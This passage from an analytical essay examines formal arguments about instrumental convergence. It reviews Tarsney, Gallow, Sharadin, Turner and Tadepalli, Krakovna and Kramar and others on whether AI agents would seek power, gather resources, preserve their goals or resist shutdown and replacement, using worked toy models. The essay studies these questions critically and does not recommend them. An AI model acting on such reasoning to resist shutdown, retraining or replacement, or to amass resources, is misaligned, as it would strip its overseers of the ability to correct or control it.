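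### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but he distinguishes them from Gallow's example of a definition that makes power trivially useful. That example defines power by an agent's ability to pursue its own ends, whereas these orderings compare situations without mentioning the agent's ends. Tarsney also thinks that the orderings cover several of the means that other writers have called convergent.

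A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery remains available to it. If it could produce the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival ranks above destruction by inclusion. Survival usually ranks higher by interiority too, unless that lottery lies on the boundary of the set of lotteries the agent could produce while alive.

Tarsney acknowledges that this involves some idealisation, and the two-door example shows why that matters. If shutdown is itself an outcome that a goal can reward, an agent that has taken the right door can no longer reach it. Inclusion and the two orderings based on interiors therefore don't rank the doors. Only permuted inclusion does, and it guarantees only that the right door is at least as likely as the left. The right door's actual share is 3/4, so these orderings can miss strong tendencies. Tarsney mentions that some relations weaker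 than permuted interiority are also strictly convergent.

Free information can never shrink the set of available lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it. Suppose a prize is in one of two identical boxes. Without looking, an agent has a 50% chance of getting the prize whichever box it chooses. If it looks first, it can give itself any chance from 0% to 100%. This helps both an agent that wants the prize and one that wants to avoid it. Tarsney relates this to the statistician I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

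Interiority would apply to all-purpose resources, such as money, energy and computing power, if they improved an agent's prospects whatever it wanted. Tarsney regards this as the most tenuous of the three applications. A resource that helps with only some goals may expand the set of lotteries in some directions but not others, in which case inclusion may apply but interiority doesn't.

A bigger limitation is that nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities that another choice would have kept open. An agent that spends a year earning money can't spend the same year doing something else. Tarsney therefore expects that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank the options of a real agent. He defends them as idealisations, like results about infinitely repeated games, which can be informative even though no real game repeats for ever.

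### Two options that power cannot rank

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no single numerical measure of a situation's power can correctly predict, for all the goal distributions he allows, that agents will usually choose the situation with the higher number. The proof uses two options, which are simplest to describe with three outcomes. The first lets the agent remove one outcome and get an even lottery over the other two. The second lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each.

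| Goal | Remove an outcome | Raise an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dreads one outcome (utilities 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Wants only one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent whose goal is to avoid one outcome favours an option that removes it, while an agent whose goal is to reach only one outcome favours an option that makes it more likely. The regularity condition requires a distribution to give every region of goals some probability, so it can't consist entirely of one type, but it can come arbitrarily close. One permitted distribution therefore makes the first option almost certain to be favoured, and another does the same for the second. A complete ranking has to put one option at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong for one of these distributions.

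The opposition persists with more than three outcomes. With ten, the first option gives nine outcomes a probability of 1/9 each, and the second gives one outcome 1/4 and the other nine 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome values the first option at 1 and the second at 11/12, while an agent that wants only one outcome values the first at 1/9 and the second at 1/4.

Most goals lie between the two types. With three outcomes, suppose the worst is worth 0, the middle one m and the best 1. Removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + m)/2, while making the best one more likely gives (3 + m)/5. Removal is better when m is more than 1/3. If we draw all three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescale them so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 2/3 of goals favour removal.

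If we draw the utilities in the same way but cube each one, every agent's order of preference stays the same, but most of the utilities move toward 0. The share favouring removal falls to about 43%, so the majority is now against it, even though both distributions meet all three of Tarsney's conditions.

He describes the difference in terms of how easy agents are to please. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal particularly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants a better chance of the few good ones. If an agent's utilities fall into a high cluster and a low one, it mainly wants some outcome from the high cluster and cares less about which. These are different sorts of power, and no single way of weighing them against each other suits every agent.

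One measure that Tarsney considers finds the highest probability that the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities. Three outcomes form eight such sets, including the empty set and the set of all three. The measure is about 0.69 for removing an outcome and 0.65 for raising one. It ranks the options, as any numerical measure would, but an agent that wants only one outcome chooses the option with the lower score. POWER can rank the two options differently for different goal distributions, but using it requires knowing about the agent's goals, which the single number was meant to make unnecessary.

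### Goals about whole histories

Convergence also depends on what a goal can assign value to. For example, a machine might press one of two buttons, A or B, at each of ten steps, while a screen shows the latest letter pressed. If the machine presses A first, the wiring burns out and the screen stays dark for all ten steps, but the machine can still press either button.

Suppose a goal gives an independent value to each possibility of a certain kind, and the machine chooses the best sequence of presses for its goal.

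| What the goal values | Possibilities if A is first | Possibilities if B is first | Share of goals favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| The whole sequence of presses and screens | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

The buttons and the wiring are the same in all three cases. When only the screens matter, burning out the wiring leaves a single possible sequence, so under almost every goal the machine does better to keep the wiring intact. When the presses matter too, the machine can still choose among 512 histories after the screen goes dark. These histories differ only in which useless buttons it presses, but the goals in the last row can assign each one a different value. As with the strings of ten symbols, both first moves leave equally many possibilities, so the bias disappears. The best behaviour under such a goal would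 usually look like aimless button-pressing.

The split is even only if the machine keeps acting after it loses control of the screen. If burning out the wiring also stopped it from pressing buttons, pressing A would be like writing the symbol that ends the string, and B would again be the better choice for 99.8% of goals. Defining goals over histories therefore removes the bias against losing influence, but not necessarily the bias against being switched off.

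The even split also doesn't make any particular goal safer. Suppose a machine's goal is for the screen to show B at the end. This counts as a goal about whole histories, even though it ignores the presses. The machine will avoid burning out the wiring, and including its goal in a larger set doesn't change that. The larger set only lowers the proportion of goals like this one, by adding a huge number that reward arbitrary sequences of useless presses. Designers therefore couldn't make a machine indifferent to losing control merely by allowing its goal to refer to its own actions.

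The 99.8% figure relies on the same kind of assumption as the flocks in Dreamland, namely that a goal might value each of the 512 letter sequences separately. If we counted short programs instead, we would need to know how common simple goals such as "keep the screen dark" are compared with ones such as "finish with B", and we can't learn that by counting histories.

### Aversion to seeking power

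An agent may also care about its actions in a less arbitrary way. It might dislike the act of seeking power, much as most people in Thorstad's example would refuse to rob a bank. Tarsney thinks that no means would be absolutely convergent if such preferences were allowed, because however useful a means is, some possible agents will dislike pursuing it enough to refuse.

A decision tree can represent an aversion of this kind only if its final outcomes record how the agent reached them. Two options then never share an outcome, because each outcome includes the choice that led to it. Inclusion and interiority therefore can't rank the options, and permuted interiority fails because neither option covers all the outcomes. Permuted inclusion can still apply, so some weak convergence remains.

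Tarsney suspects that strict convergence may survive as well. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power seems no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities would then cancel out, so the usefulness of power would still make agents more likely to seek it. He leaves a full analysis to future work.

An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker the prediction becomes. Suppose that having more power would increase every agent's expected utility by 0.1. If agents had no preferences about the act of seeking power, they would all seek it. Now suppose that each agent also likes or dislikes the act by an amount drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. An agent then seeks power if this amount is more than −0.1, which happens 55% of the time, so convergence is still strict but the prediction is only slightly better than chance.

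This majority also depends on attraction and aversion being equally common. If the amounts ranged from −1.2 to 0.8, only 45% of agents would seek power, even though power would be just as useful to all of them. Tarsney's argument from ignorance gives no reason to expect a shift in that direction, but someone who knew developers had trained an agent to avoid seizing control might have reason to expect one. Training that also rewarded the agent for winning or making money might shift the amounts the other way.

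## Testing the proposed strategies one at a time

The results so far rank situations by how much an agent could do in them. To find out whether agents would pursue money, technology or their own survival, we have to compare plans. Yudkowsky's test requires the best plan in a class X to beat the best plan outside it for most goals.

His Arbital entry uses air tickets to show why it is not enough for a plan to beat doing nothing. Buying a $20,000 ticket is better than staying at home if a traveller wants to reach her destination. But if a $400 ticket also gets her there, she has little reason to buy the expensive one, because the cheaper ticket leaves her $19,600 more for everything else she wants.

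The same applies to gathering matter and energy. The best plan that gathers nothing may use the agent's existing resources very cleverly. We have to show that for most goals, some plan that gathers more does better than that one, even after accounting for the time, effort and risk of gathering.

The answer also depends on how broadly we define X. If X includes every plan that uses any extra energy, almost all plans belong to it, so the claim is true but harmless. The claim becomes alarming if X includes only plans that take all the energy within reach, but it is then much harder to establish.

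### What counts as promoting a goal

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) argues that Bostrom's thesis seems plausible partly because it leaves the comparison unstated. In Sharadin's reconstruction, the first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Together they imply that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second.

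On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Sharadin tests three baselines from the philosophical literature on Artie, who wants an academic job and later wants tenure:

- **Doing nothing.** Suppose Artie will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
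- **Not doing the action in question.** An email to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job. If Artie didn't write to the chair, he would write to the dean. Writing to the chair therefore doesn't raise his chances above this baseline, even though it guarantees him the job.
- **The probability just before the action.** Artie will probably publish regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure. Allowing for the small chance that he won't, his overall chance is about 91%. Publishing only now and then would give him a 75% chance, so by this baseline it counts as working against tenure, although it is far better than never publishing.

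Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing now and then promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Claims of this kind can sound more alarming than they are. Cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal Sharadin's imaginary Brett might have better than cooking and eating poison would, but this gives his neighbours reason to worry only if he is likely to face that choice.

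Sharadin thinks the same is true of resources. Acquiring extreme amounts promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if an agent must choose between the two. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous in many more situations, but it doesn't promote most goals we might think of. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with an extreme amount. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income for every agent, artificial or human, would prevent agents from having to choose between extreme resources and none.

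Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating more decimals of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that even if having extreme resources would help with such a goal, trying to get them might not, because they are harder to get and a failed attempt can do more damage.

These arguments show that Bostrom hasn't established the general claim, but they don't show that it is false. A basic income would do little for an agent that could always use more. Even the gum buyer could use a million dollars to guard against unlikely problems, such as the shop being shut. An ideally rational agent would take any net gain, however small. The gum buyer has no reason to seek the million because earning it would take far longer than "right now" allows.

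Sharadin considers a second account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, even if it doesn't make finishing more likely. But having an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which Sharadin has his gum. He concludes that on this account, resources promote only goals that are themselves about resources.

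This argument is weaker. If the account considers only an action's immediate result, buying a train ticket to Paris doesn't promote the goal of being in Paris. If it considers the whole future, a world in which the agent gathers resources and then counts more sand better matches the goal of counting sand. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, which brings back the question of what to compare.

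### When gathering resources pays

A simple model shows how the comparison depends on time. An invented machine makes one unit of some product per step. It can stop for T steps to build equipment that multiplies its output rate by k. If everything must stop at a deadline H, the machine makes H units by starting at once and k(H − T) by building the equipment first. Building pays only if

H > kT/(k − 1).

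If building takes three steps and doubles the rate, it increases total output only when the deadline is more than six steps away. With exactly six steps, both plans make six units.

Suppose there is no deadline, but each step of delay multiplies the value of a unit by γ. Starting at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), and building first is worth kγ^T/(1 − γ). Building first is better only if γ is greater than k^(−1/T), which is about 0.79 in the same example.

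| Effect of three steps of building | Deadline must exceed | Without a deadline, γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises by 10% | 33 steps | 0.97 |
| Output doubles | 6 steps | 0.79 |
| Output rises tenfold | 3.3 steps | 0.46 |

A limit on how much the agent wants has a similar effect. If the machine has to make N units as soon as possible, starting at once takes N steps and building first takes T + N/k. Building first is faster only if N is greater than kT/(k − 1), the same threshold as before. If the machine first builds the equipment that doubles its output, it needs 5.5 steps instead of 5 to make five units, but only 13 instead of 20 to make twenty.

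Gallow's agent that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has a very small task of this kind. It makes only one delivery, so it has no later deliveries in which to make up the time it spends on better equipment. If an agent is in no hurry, resources can still help by making success more reliable, as the new van did.

We can also use the model to work out how far an agent would go in increasing its rate. Suppose the deadline is twenty steps away and the machine can double its rate as often as it likes, with each doubling taking three steps.

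| Doublings before production starts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units made by the deadline | 20 | 34 | 56 | 88 | 128 | 160 | 128 |

The best plan spends fifteen of the twenty steps on preparation and reaches 32 times the original capacity. So an agent with an open-ended goal and a fairly near deadline might do better with extreme than with moderate resources, contrary to what Sharadin's examples might lead us to expect. But this depends on every round of preparation being as productive as the last. If each round instead adds one unit per step to the rate, the best plan stops preparing after three rounds and makes 44 units.

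With no deadline, endless opportunities for doubling and a γ above 0.79, the machine always gains by doubling once more before it starts production. So no plan is best, and a machine that kept choosing to double would never make anything. Real returns must eventually fall, because space and materials run out. Knowing that an agent's goal is open-ended is therefore not enough to predict how much it would gather.

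The same inequality applies to better technology and cognitive enhancement, with T as the time spent on research or self-improvement and k as the resulting gain. Cognitive enhancement has the added risk that an agent altering its own mind might also alter its goal. In the twenty-step example, one doubling raises output from 20 units to 34. If a botched upgrade would make the agent's output worthless to its original goal, a single upgrade is worthwhile only if the chance of botching it is below about 41%.

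### Survival and replacement

The calculation also gives a counterexample to self-preservation. Suppose the operators want to shut the machine down and spend T steps installing a successor that makes the same product k times as fast. If the machine resists, it makes H units, and if it accepts, the successor makes k(H − T). So if the machine's only goal is to get the product made, it should accept replacement under exactly the conditions that would justify stopping to build better equipment.

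Survival is part of the best plan when there is still work to do and nobody else would do it as well. Many goals meet this condition, because few other agents want the same thing. Tarsney's ranking of survival above destruction doesn't conflict with this, because he assumes that a surviving agent could produce the same result by standing aside. Operators may replace a system because they want its successor to have a different goal, which gives the system a reason to resist replacement that it wouldn't have if the successor shared its goal.

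### Random desires

The machine has a goal about quantity, so more equipment can obviously help it. Gallow tries not to assume anything of the kind. He calls the desires in his model, which give a number to every possible world, "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for them meet three conditions:

- We expect the agent to value every world equally.
- Each world is as likely to exceed that common value by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
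- The values are independent, so learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

Gallow mainly considers what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which each possible world includes the act that led to it. An agent that wants digits of pi might therefore dislike interrupting its calculations to acquire resources. In such decisions, every act is uniquely best under infinitely many possible desires. This need not be true if different acts can lead to the same world. Suppose an agent can either bring about any world for certain or take a gamble that might produce any of them. If it cares only about the result, it never strictly prefers the gamble to every certain act.

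He starts with one-off decisions and proves that random desires are as likely to favour act A over act B as the reverse. This holds whatever the two acts are, so we should expect an even split in a one-off choice between acquiring resources and leaving them alone. The proof relies on symmetry: if we reflect a desire around the common value, so that everything above it moves the same distance below it and vice versa, we get an equally likely desire with the opposite preference.

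With three or more acts, the chances of being chosen need not be equal. Gallow also assumes that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. An act with a certain result scores 1, while one with a hundred equally likely results scores 0.1. In the second case, good and bad results tend to average out, so the act is rarely the best or the worst option. Random desires therefore produce a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that in a grand-world decision with n options, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, so the minimum with three options is 25%.

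Analyzing a decision with several stages requires an assumption about how the agent plans. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later self will choose and plans accordingly. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best on its own.

Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a predictor that is never wrong. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would hand over one paperclip at the second stage, it has already given the agent 100 paperclips. Otherwise, it has given the agent none. At the first stage, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose the agent chooses whichever act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. The sophisticated version knows that it would refuse to hand over the paperclip if it learned the prediction, so it gives up 90 to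 avoid learning it and expects to finish with 9. The resolute version keeps the 90, hands over one paperclip as planned, and expects to finish with 99.

Resolute and sophisticated agents both tend to keep choices open. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires for them are drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a one in ten chance that it wants the first prize most, and so a nine in ten chance that it prefers to wait. A resolute agent waits because most plans begin with waiting, and a sophisticated one waits because the best later prize is probably better than the first.

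A similar mechanism favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between prizes a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can get whichever prize it now values more. Gallow shows that it is more likely than not to keep them, even if it also cares about whether its desires change. There are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If the values it assigns to these results are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time, because keeping them gives it the better of two results and changing them gives it only one.

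### What Gallow does not find

Gallow finds no general bias toward self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological innovation or resource acquisition, and the bias toward leaving less to chance doesn't produce one. An agent that enhances its own mind can't be sure what its improved self will choose, so enhancement may leave more to chance. The survival of a novel and disruptive agent may also make the future harder to predict.

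The bias toward later choices isn't a bias toward survival either. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. If it can play up to nine rounds, it has ten plans, from stopping at once to playing all nine, and nine of them begin with roulette. If all ten plans are equally likely to be the best, roulette is the best first move for nine desires in ten.

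He is also cautious about inferring a threat to humanity from these biases. An agent might want to remove people who could restrict its later choices, but it might also face fewer decisions in a world without people. Even if a bias made an act more likely, the act could still be improbable. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion may choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either.

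A critic objected online that none of the models included actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that he had aimed to prove results about every decision, not one particular scenario. The critic also pointed out that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow answered that he had started with one-off decisions to introduce the main ideas and then extended the results to decisions with several stages.

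Gallow's result for one-off choices applies to every pair of acts, but his conclusions about longer decisions depend on the decision. Suppose an agent can choose one of two goods now, or earn money first and then choose one of eight others. If the values it assigns to the ten goods are drawn independently from the same distribution, it earns the money first for 80% of desires, because its favorite is among those eight. In this decision, Gallow's bias toward later choices is also a bias toward acquiring resources, and he accepts that the two can overlap. Agents could therefore still have a strong bias toward resources in the decisions they usually face, even though Gallow found no general one.

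### Similar worlds

The most questionable part of Gallow's model is its assumption that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values any other. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one, but in the model, liking the first is no evidence that it will like the second. If agents value similar worlds similarly, some of his results change a great deal.

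The even split between two one-off acts remains as long as each desire is as likely as its reflection, but the bias toward certainty weakens. Suppose two acts have certain results and a third act has a hundred equally likely results. Under Gallow's assumptions with normal distributions, the third act is best about 25% of the time, and each of the others about 37%. If the hundred results differ only in the position of a speck of dust, and the agent values them alike, each act is best a third of the time.

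The case for playing roulette also becomes much weaker. If the agent doesn't care how many rounds it plays before it survives or dies, only the half of possible desires that value death above survival favour playing. The case for keeping one's desires becomes stronger, because an agent that cares only about which prize it gets, and not about whether its desires change, never gains by adopting new desires that will determine its choice.

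The effect on resources is even larger. Suppose an agent can make ten kinds of goods, and each kind is equally likely to count for or against its goal. If each extra unit matters as much as the last, more free equipment helps unless the agent dislikes all ten kinds, which is true of one goal in 1,024. Under independence, twice as much of something is as likely to be worse as better, so equipment helps only by adding options. Assuming independence also leaves out the disadvantage of delay, because the agent is as likely to prefer the later of two otherwise identical deliveries as the earlier one.

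Gallow doesn't address this objection in his paper, but he defends his distribution. He argues that if intelligence places no limits on what an agent can want, we shouldn't treat some desires as more probable than others. He also warns against considering only the desires that come to mind, because this projects human concerns onto an alien intelligence.

That warning applies to our assumptions about which worlds an agent would find similar, but it doesn't justify treating the agent's values for different worlds as independent. Three hundred yes-or-no facts distinguish 2^300 possible worlds, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an agent couldn't store a separate, unrelated value for each. Any real agent has to judge worlds by a limited number of features or rules, so its values for different worlds will be related. We may not know which features matter to it, but if they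 include quantities it can increase, Gallow's result gives little reason to doubt that resources would help.

### Can an agent rationally drop its goal?

Gallow and Bostrom agree that agents will often preserve their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is supposed to follow from means-rationality alone, even if an agent's final goals are arbitrary.

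Suppose an agent wants a wall built by Friday but deletes this goal on Wednesday, and as a result nobody finishes the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, the agent hasn't failed to take a required means to a goal it has, because by Friday it no longer wants the wall. They claim only that an agent could abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational, not that agents will do so.

An obvious reply is that the agent still wants the wall on Wednesday, when it decides. It knows that it must keep the goal to get the wall, and it chooses not to. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. But an agent takes the means to an end before the end is due. If the agent threw away its only bricks on Wednesday, we could call that irrational without waiting until Friday, and deleting the goal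 also prevents the wall from being built.

The timing argument also seems to prove too much. If the agent destroys itself on Wednesday instead, it has no goals on Friday, so it never fails at a goal it has at that time. Unless ending a goal differs in some relevant way from ending the agent that has it, self-destruction wouldn't be instrumentally irrational either, even for an agent that desperately wanted the wall.

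The disagreement is partly about what it means to have a goal. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal gives a finished wall a value of 1 and an unfinished wall 0, so on Wednesday it keeps the goal. Another agent might judge each day by whatever goal it has on that day. This agent loses nothing by deleting its goal, and if it could choose a replacement, it would do best to pick a goal that is very easy to satisfy, such as wanting the sun to rise. An agent that looked only one step ahead might also drop its goal, because it wouldn't consider the effect on Friday.

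The theory of expected utility described earlier applies to agents that judge the future by their present goals. For them, the timing problem gives no good reason to doubt goal preservation. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* points to an assumption that Bostrom's thesis needs, which is that agents do judge the future this way. An agent can pursue a goal today without caring whether its later self will share it, and we can't tell from its intelligence alone whether it cares.

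Even for an agent that judges everything by its present goal, giving up that goal is sometimes the best way to achieve it. If the agent wants a wall finished, and a builder offers to finish it if the agent first deletes that goal, deleting the goal is the best way to get the wall. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one makes it want to press the left. It can keep its present goal only by never pressing the left button, and then it achieves nothing.

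### Conditions and counterexamples

The table covers Bostrom's five strategies and the two further biases that Gallow finds. The conditions describe when an agent's best plan is likely to include each strategy. They don't account for the chance that an attempt fails or for the reactions of other agents, who might prefer trade to a fight over resources.

| Strategy | Conditions it needs | Strongest counterexample |
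|---|---|---|
| Survival | Work remains, and nobody else would do it as well | A successor with the same goal will soon work twice as fast |
| Goal preservation | The agent judges the future by its present goal, and success depends on its own later efforts | A builder will finish the wall only if the agent deletes its goal |
| Cognitive enhancement | Enough work remains to repay the time spent, and the upgrade is unlikely to alter the goal | An upgrade that makes the agent faster but will probably change what it wants |
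| Better technology | The deadline, or the amount of work, exceeds kT/(k − 1) | An agent that has to deliver one quart of milk as soon as possible |
| Resources | The goal can use more than the agent has, and the gain exceeds the cost of gathering | An agent with a dollar that wants a stick of gum right now |
| Keeping choices open | The later options differ in ways the agent cares about, and waiting costs little | An agent already has the prize it values most, and waiting would lose it |
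| Leaving less to chance | There are at least three options, and the uncertain results differ in ways the agent cares about | An agent that prefers not to know what the future holds |

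## From ideal decision-makers to trained systems

The theorems describe optimal policies, but training rarely produces one. Engineers usually start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and let it act or make predictions. A training algorithm then changes the values in ways that would have earned more reward or produced fewer errors. The resulting policy may not have reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes the network, and so affects what it does in new situations, but doesn't ensure that it will aim for reward there.

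A trained agent may therefore pursue its goal badly, or pursue a goal that nobody rewarded. Turner and Tadepalli mainly address bad planning.

### Retargetable decision rules

Suppose an agent has to take one of three items. A small box contains a pen, and a large box contains a mug and a book. The agent assigns the items utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which it can do in six ways. If it takes the item with the highest utility, it opens the large box in four of the six cases, because the pen ranks highest in only two.

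Turner and Tadepalli show that this bias doesn't require good choices. They consider decision rules that have a parameter, such as a utility function, and give a probability for each choice. Let A be the small box, B the large box, and p(A | θ) the probability that the rule picks an item from A when its parameter is θ. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

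p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

A single rearrangement turns every setting that favours the small box into one that favours the large box. For an agent that takes the best item, swapping the utilities of the pen and the mug does this, and so does swapping those of the pen and the book. As with the two doors, the two swaps produce no settings in common, so settings that favour the large box outnumber those that favour the small one by at least two to one. If there are n such rearrangements and their results never coincide, the ratio is at least n to one.

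The table counts how many of the six assignments make each box more likely.

| Decision rule | Large box | Equal | Small box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the item with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the item with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, with much higher odds for better items | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among items worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among all items | 6 | 0 | 0 |
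| Always take the pen | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that wants the worst item also tends to open the large box, because the worst item is more likely to be there. The bias therefore comes from the sizes of the boxes, not from the agent's rationality.

Choosing at random among options that are good enough is a form of satisficing. Turner and Tadepalli write in summarising their example that two-thirds of the permutations favour the larger set under this rule too, but in their figures only two of the six do, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds, because ties don't count against it. If one item is worth 10 and the other two are worth 0, only one item is good enough, and the permutations favour the larger set over the smaller by exactly two to one.

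Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If the larger set contains n relabelled copies of the smaller one, such a rule favours the larger set for at least n times as many settings as it favours the smaller. This covers agents that draw a few plans at random and follow the best one. It also covers quantilisers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options and are a proposed safer alternative to maximisers.

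A rule that always takes the pen doesn't qualify, because changing the utilities has no effect on it. A satisficer with a default doesn't qualify either. If it takes the pen whenever the pen is worth at least 3, and otherwise looks in the large box, it takes the pen in four of the six cases. Unlike the satisficer in the table, which treats all acceptable items alike, it favours the pen. An agent that accepted shutdown unless the result was intolerable would resemble the satisficer with a default, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

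It also matters what the parameter redirects, because retargetability leads to survival only if the agent chooses actions by their distant results. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can start by moving in one of four directions or by jumping. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. If a rule assigns utilities directly to the five first moves, the player will choose a different move and die under most settings. If the rule instead assigns utilities to the places where the player might end up, the player will climb down under most settings, because it can reach many more places alive.

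Turner and Tadepalli extend the idea to learning by treating the whole training process as a decision rule that takes a reward function as its parameter and outputs a trained policy. Changing the rewards doesn't redirect every training process. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for video games, explores too poorly to train a policy that leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms can't make the player fetch them. If an algorithm has explored far enough to find a sword in another room, swapping the rewards for the sword and for a key in the first room can change which item the player fetches.

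They only speculate about how this would work in advanced systems. A network might come to plan with goals of its own, and different reward functions might produce different goals. Even if this is right, the theorem counts reward functions that engineers could have chosen, and engineers don't choose them at random.

### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) look at the goals an agent could have learned from its training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions were best in every state it visited during training.

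One example is CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. The engineers correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so training didn't distinguish that goal from reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 experiment, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the trained agent reaches a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. Their argument has four steps:

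1. The agent never visited the states beyond this point during training, so rearranging their rewards doesn't affect how well a goal fits its training behaviour.
2. Suppose the agent's goal favours shutdown. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states again and again. If it is patient enough, shutdown can be best only if its single reward is higher than the reward for any of those states.
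3. Exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives another goal that fits the training. Under the new goal, the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly by staying on, so it avoids shutdown.
4. With n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that oppose it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that aren't indifferent therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

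As an invented example, suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a room where the agent would stay permanently, and γ is 0.9. The room's reward then counts ten times. A goal that gives 8 to shutdown and 0.5 to the room favours shutdown, by 8 to 5. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 0.5 and the room worth 80.

Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions and hope that later work will relax them:

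- The agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function.
- It is equally likely to learn any goal in the training-compatible set.
- The environment has a finite number of states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- The agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited during training.

Ruling out negative rewards greatly reduces the share of goals for which shutdown is better. If we draw the rewards for shutdown and the room uniformly between −1 and 1, shutdown is better for half of all goals. If we draw them between 0 and 1, it is better for only 5%, because its reward has to be more than ten times the room's.

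The argument also seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states by acting differently during training, a condition that isn't on the list. Suppose the agent never opened a certain door. An agent whose goal included a huge reward behind that door would have opened it, so that goal doesn't fit what the agent did. Exchanging rewards can therefore turn a goal that fits the training into one that doesn't. CoinRun avoids this problem because the designers decide where the coin goes.

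*The Veto Variable* points out that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealisation (optimality) with another (compatibility with training). A later paper, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), starts from the opposite case, an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, and examines how fragile that behaviour is.

### The objection from permuted goals

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines that you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. You have never been in this situation, but you know you shouldn't steal the snake. You could also kill it or use it to frighten children, but these extra options hardly reduce the chance that you will walk away. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an artificial agent's chance of walking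 away would be at most one half and would fall with each extra option.

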